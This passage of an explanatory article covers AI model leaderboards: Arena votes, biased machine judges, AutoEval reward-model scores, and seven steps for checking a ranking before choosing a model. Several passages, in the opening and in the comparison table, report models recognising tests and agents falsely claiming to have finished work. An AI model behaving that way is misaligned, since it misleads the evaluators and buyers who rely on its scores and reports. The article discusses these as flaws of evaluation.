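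Anonymous use by real people avoids part of the problem. Most requests on Text Arena have no official solution and come from people who want an answer, so they are harder for a model to recognise as a test. But a provider that runs its model on its own servers may be able to tell which requests come from Arena, and could then serve a better version there than its customers get. In agent tasks, Arena's tools might also be distinctive enough for a model to recognise.

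Voters are also easier to fool than a hidden test, because an agent can claim to have finished work that it hasn't. Hiding the models' names helps keep brand loyalty from influencing votes, but it doesn't prevent these false claims.

### Machine judges

Many benchmarks now use AI models to mark answers that a simple program can't. Arena found in September 2026 that these judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. For example, if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68%. On Arena's scale, that would turn a deficit of 70 points into a lead of 131.

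A model acting as a judge may sometimes be right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that most of this preference was deserved because the judge's answers were better. The preference did harm when the judge had got the question wrong itself, presumably because a model that makes an error when writing an answer tends to repeat it when marking one. Arena's comparison with human voters doesn't completely settle how much of the preference is bias, since a judge may notice mistakes that voters miss.

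If an AI judge favours its own answers, replacing it with another model from the same company may not remove the bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI judges with human experts and found that some also favoured other models from their own family. It is safer to use a judge from a company with no model in the contest, or a panel of judges from several companies.

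Neither precaution helps with a preference that most judges share. Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University tested whether AI judges gave different verdicts when the same answers were presented differently. On average, the judges reversed 28.6% of their verdicts, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may be more consistent. But in its October 2026 guidance on auditing AI judges, Google still warns that they can favour long answers, react to the order of the options and miss unsafe content, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Operators can show each pair of answers in both orders and compare a sample of verdicts with those of human experts.

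### AutoEval: Arena scores before the votes arrive

Arena now uses a machine judge in its rankings. Collecting enough votes on a new model takes days, so on July 30, 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which can produce a provisional score in under an hour.

AutoEval relies on a reward model, an AI model trained on millions of Arena votes to give each answer a number for how much voters would like it. Arena describes four steps:

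1. Arena takes real requests from recent battles, along with the answers that other models gave.
2. The new model answers the same requests.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that a voter would choose the new one.
4. Arena combines these artificial votes with human votes on the other models and calculates the new model's score in the usual way.

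If the reward model gives the new answer a score of r₁ and the old one a score of r₂, the probability in the third step is

P(new answer wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A difference of 1 therefore counts as 73% of a win for the new model and 27% of a win for the other. This keeps more information than recording only the winner, because a narrow preference counts for less than a strong one.

Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score the models released afterwards. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes, and most scores fell within the confidence intervals of the human scores. The reward model also predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. It writes none of the answers it judges, so it should be less prone to self-preference.

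These are good results for a first estimate, but a high correlation over a long list doesn't mean the top of the list is in the right order. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. The first and fifth models on the September Text Arena list were only 8 points apart, so a reader should wait for the votes before ranking models that close.

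AutoEval also inherits the tastes and blind spots of past voters. Arena acknowledges that the reward model needs regular retraining because those tastes change, and that a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool before a full test. That would reduce the number of votes needed, but it could also increase the advantage providers get from private testing. At 1,000 votes per variant, the number of voters limits how many variants a provider can try. If providers could screen variants with the reward model, they could try hundreds. Later human votes would remove only the part of the selected variant's gain that came from luck.

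Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted. The updates are the most important safeguard because human votes can correct a bad prediction, though not a preference that the reward model learned from such votes.

### Where one method can check the other

Agreement between two rankings is more convincing when the rankings have different weaknesses. If a model does well on Arena and on a private benchmark scored by running the model's code, long answers and attractive formatting are unlikely to explain both results. They might explain both if an AI judge scored the benchmark instead.

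| Fault | In a benchmark | In a vote ranking | Where one checks the other | Where both fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training towards the test | The model has seen the answers | The model has learned voters' tastes | New requests expose memorised answers, and fixed marking ignores taste | The provider trained for both |
| Saturation | The best scores approach 100% | The leaders bunch together | A harder benchmark can separate bunched models | The tasks and requests are all too easy |
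| Wrong marking | The key or test is faulty | Voters miss an error | Voters don't use the key, and tests catch hidden errors | The fault is invisible and no test covers it |
| Harness and settings | The evaluator's setup helps or hurts a model | Arena's setup does the same | Results from two different setups show whether the order holds | The buyer's setup differs from both |
| Cheating and test recognition | The model finds or recalls the solution | The model falsely claims success | Real requests rarely have a solution to find, and hidden tests expose false claims | The provider recognises both evaluators' traffic |
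| Machine judges | The judge favours its own answers | AutoEval repeats past voters' tastes | Human votes reveal self-preference | Judges and voters both reward length and formatting |

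## How to check a ranking before relying on it

In late November 2026, three models from three companies each led a different ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon led Text Arena (Arena, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis. All three rankings may be right about what they measured. Someone choosing a model, or judging a claim that a model is "number one", can use the seven steps below to work out which result matters. Each step includes a warning sign that should stop the reader from relying on the ranking, at least until they have dealt with the problem.

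### 1. State the decision

Suppose a company wants a model to fix reported bugs in its online shop. It should first write down the job, who will check the work, how much harm a failure would do, and its budget. It might write, "Fix bugs overnight for at most $3 each, with a programmer reviewing every fix in the morning." For that job, cost matters a lot, speed matters little, and a pleasant chat manner doesn't matter.

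The decision may also rule out some models. If the company can't send its code to outside servers, it needs a model with public weights. At the end of October 2026, the best of these scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, while the overall leader scored 59. The order of the top ten then doesn't matter to the company. A reader who would make the same decision whatever the order doesn't need to check the ranking any further.

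A journalist can reword a headline's "the world's best AI" as "the highest score on this ranking, on this date, at this setting". If the announcement doesn't give those details, the journalist can't check the claim.

### 2. Find out what the ranking measured

A model can rank first overall without being the best at the job you need it for. GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's Capabilities Index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But Epoch AI's Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but call it bad at software engineering. The company with the online shop should therefore look for a coding score.

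Even that score may rest on few tasks. GDPx has 206 tasks across 11 fields. If they are spread evenly, software engineering has about 19, and the score of a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

A model's rank depends on the tests used as well as on the model itself. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each scored 53 on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. At the end of October, at the same effort settings, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced version 5, which added tests of coding and scientific research, upgraded three others and dropped three more. Astra's eight-point lead almost certainly came from this change in the tests.

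The reader has reason to stop at this step if the ranking includes no tasks like their own, or if the scores being compared come from two versions of an index.

Ideally, readers would set the weights themselves. Jung and colleagues built a tool for doing this with Arena's 2025 votes. It sorts the requests into topics, such as web design or travel, and recalculates the ranking as the user selects topics and adjusts their weights. Ten practitioners tried it, and the researchers concluded that it helped them consider more than the overall ranking. The study didn't test whether they chose better models as a result.

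Narrow topics also have too few votes. The tool's finest level divides requests into 400 groups, which average about 340 votes each. Each of the 53 models appears in only about 13 of those votes, far too few to rank the models. A reader who wants a ranking for one narrow task will usually have to settle for a broader category or run a test.

### 3. Match the version, the effort setting and the harness

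The ranked model should be the one the buyer will run. These are two models' scores on Artificial Analysis at the end of October, with the average cost per task.

| Effort | Claude Opus 5.5 | Cost per task | GPT-6.1 Sol | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 58 | $10.04 | 55 | $1.27 |
| Xhigh | 57 | $6.05 | 52 | $0.76 |
| High | 52 | $3.46 | 50 | $0.59 |
| Medium | 48 | $2.45 | 46 | $0.36 |
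| Low | 35 | $0.98 | 35 | $0.16 |

Opus leads by three points at max effort, but it runs at medium by default. At medium, it scores lower than GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort and costs about four times as much. Opus also took almost 11 minutes to begin its answer at max, compared with 13 seconds at medium. The company with the online shop could accept that delay, but its limit of $3 a bug would probably rule out every Opus setting above medium.

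The same list shows the Opus scores as "with fallback", meaning another model may answer when a safeguard blocks the first one. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. But as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains, customers' software that called Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless its developer had turned the fallback on. Some evaluators counted those refusals as failures and others didn't, so two honest scores for the same model could differ.

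A ranking may also list the same model more than once, at different settings. In mid-November, Fable 5.2 held the first three places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* at its three highest settings, so Gemini 4 Carbon was fourth on the list even though it was the second-ranked model.

The harness should also match the buyer's, since a model that could run the shop's tests during the evaluation may do worse without them. If a ranking doesn't name the setting and tools it used, or if the buyer won't pay for them, the buyer can't rely on its score to describe the product they would use.

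### 4. Check the margins, the ties and the preliminary marks

People often reprint rankings without their margins of error. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (April 2026) gave the bank's readers a numbered list of Arena's top models without their scores. Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) was first and Claude Opus 4.6 was second, but readers couldn't tell from the list whether they were 2 points apart or 50.

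Arena's own overview of November 22 gives scores but no margins of error. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1527, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. By the usual formula, a 7-point lead means winning about 51% of votes between the two. Fifth and tenth place are only 6 points apart.

A reader can check whether chance could explain a lead by finding the two models' plus-or-minus figures on the full list, squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is the margin on the difference between the two scores, and the lead should be larger than that. If both figures were 5, the margin would be 7.1 points, slightly more than Carbon's lead. Vals AI's error bars show one standard error, so they need doubling first.

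If the lead is smaller than this margin, or if Arena marks a score as preliminary or labels it "AutoEval", the reader can treat the two models as tied and choose on price. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 in September at about 40% of Fable 5.1's cost per task.

### 5. Check who paid and who chose what to publish

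Artificial Analysis disclosed that it had helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5 before release, and it announced on launch day that the model ranked first. Early access gives buyers an outside test when they most want one, but it also means that the provider chose who would test the model first. Most buyers lose nothing by waiting a few days for results from other testers.

A provider also chooses which results to advertise. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx but eighth on the Vals Index. It also ranked first at building interactive 3D scenes, where it led Fable 5.2 by 1318 to 1271, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI could truthfully have advertised any of these results. With so many rankings available, most leading models are probably first on at least one, so a reader should look up how the model did on the others.

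Neither Arena nor Vals AI publishes a list of its customers, so readers usually can't rule out that a provider paid the company ranking its models. They can check whether that company publishes results that make providers look bad, and whether it tests models from companies that don't pay it. A claim is not worth relying on if it can be traced only to the provider, or to a private test whose other results nobody has seen.

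### 6. Consult a ranking made the other way

A buyer who started with a benchmark ranking should also check a ranking based on votes, and vice versa. The table shows where four leading models ranked in November 2026. For Artificial Analysis, it counts each model once, at its best setting.

| Model | Text Arena, Nov 22 | Vals Index, Nov 25 | Artificial Analysis, Nov 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th | 1st | 1st |
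| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in the top 15 | 8th | 2nd |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th | 5th | 4th |

Much of Astra's drop between the two benchmark indices comes from the subjects they emphasize. Astra trails Fable 5.2 by 3.7 points on the Vals Index, and a single test of financial questions accounts for about 2.3 of those points. The Intelligence Index gives a quarter of its weight to science, one of Astra's strengths. A bank and a physics laboratory could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same two rankings.

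Astra's absence from Text Arena's top 15 is harder to interpret. The model was only about a week old, so it may not have had enough votes. But no other OpenAI model was in the top 15 either, although Arena had added GPT-6 Astra in September.

The rankings agree much more about which models are strong than about which is strongest. Ten models have scores on both Text Arena's overview and the Vals Index, and the correlation between the two rankings of them is about 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Among the six models that Text Arena's voters liked best, the correlation is about −0.3, so the models they preferred tended, if anything, to do slightly worse on the Vals Index.

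The two benchmark indices agree more closely. Across 29 models, the correlation between Artificial Analysis at the end of October and the Vals Index in late November is about 0.95, but it is only about 0.3 among the eight models that scored 50 or more on Artificial Analysis. Both indices also include Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the rankings are reliable.

Figures based on six or eight models are rough, and any two rankings will agree less when the models are closely matched. But claims to be number one are nearly always about closely matched models.

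*RSI Arena*, the contest between chat assistants trained by AI agents, gives a more controlled comparison. For each assistant, Huang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base model's score and that of NVIDIA's own assistant it had closed on each of 12 benchmarks, then took the median. These medians had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, but with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

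Some types of benchmark matched the human ratings much better than others. WildBench, in which an AI judge marks answers to realistic chat requests, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings. Competition mathematics was a poor guide. The assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a school mathematics contest, came eighth in the human ratings.

Eight of the ten assistants narrowed their gap to NVIDIA's in the style-adjusted human ratings after the agents retrained them using the votes. But benchmark scores barely moved, and changes in the two measures had a correlation of −0.19. The sample is too small to show that no relationship exists, but it suggests that an update can please users without improving benchmark scores. A buyer who cares about both should check both after every update.

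When two rankings differ by more than their margins of error and the reader can't explain why, neither should settle the choice. They can still be used to make a shortlist. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are in the top five on all three lists, so a buyer with no special needs could reasonably start with those two.

### 7. Test the shortlist on real work

There is little direct evidence that a model's rank predicts how well it will do in a particular workplace. The web-development project Ruby on Rails (2026) ran 17 models three times on each of 21 tasks. Five of those models also have published scores on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index.

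| Model | Intelligence Index | Runs solved in the Rails test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 84% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 42 | 83% |

Encouragingly, the order is the same apart from the tie at the top. But the three points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 amounted to one solved run in 63. Kimi K3 solved 90%, as many as Fable 5, although the index apparently placed it no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. With 21 tasks, some of these differences are bound to be chance.

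A model can rank first and still not be good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's own index.

The company with the online shop could run its own test on 100 bugs that its programmers have already fixed. It should hide those fixes from the models, give both models the same bugs and the same tools, and decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. If people judge the models' fixes, they shouldn't know which model wrote each one.

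Suppose both models fix 60 of the bugs, model A alone fixes 14, model B alone fixes 8, and neither fixes the other 18. A has fixed 74 and B 68, so A leads by 6 percentage points. The 78 bugs on which they had the same result don't help to separate them. If a is the number only A fixed, b the number only B fixed and n the number of bugs, the 95% margin on the lead is about

1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

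Here that is 1.96 × √(22 − 0.36) / 100, or about 9 points. The true difference could be anything from a 3-point lead for B to a 15-point lead for A, so the test doesn't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 about 29% of the time.

With 400 bugs in the same proportions, the split would be 56 to 32 and the margin about 4.6 points, so chance would not easily explain A's 6-point lead. But a 400-bug test would still miss a true lead of this size about a quarter of the time, and the company would need about 640 bugs to detect it 90% of the time. If each model were tested on a different set of 100 bugs, the margin would grow from 9 points to almost 13.

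Running a model on each bug several times, as Ruby on Rails did, shows how consistent the model is, but it isn't a substitute for testing on more bugs. If the company tests ten models and picks the one with the highest score, that model may have won partly by luck, just as a provider that tests many private variants can get a high score by luck. The company should therefore confirm the winner on new bugs.

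It should also record the cost of each attempt. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both solved 58 of the 63 Rails runs, but Fable's runs cost $75 in total and Opus's cost $120. A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower total cost. Arena lists Fable 5.2 at twice the price of Opus 5.5 per token, yet on the Vals Index Fable cost $17.94 per test and Opus $24.77, because Opus used almost twice as many tokens.

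Suppose model A costs $1.20 per bug attempted, model B costs $0.60, and A fixes six more bugs out of every 100. Over 100 bugs, A costs $60 more, so each extra fix costs $10. A is worth the extra money if dealing with a failed fix takes $15 worth of a programmer's time, but not if it takes $5 worth.

That calculation assumes that A's lead is real, which the 100-bug test didn't show. If the margin of error on that lead still includes zero, the company should not treat A as the better model. It can buy the cheaper one, or collect more bugs for testing if knowing the difference would be worth the expense.
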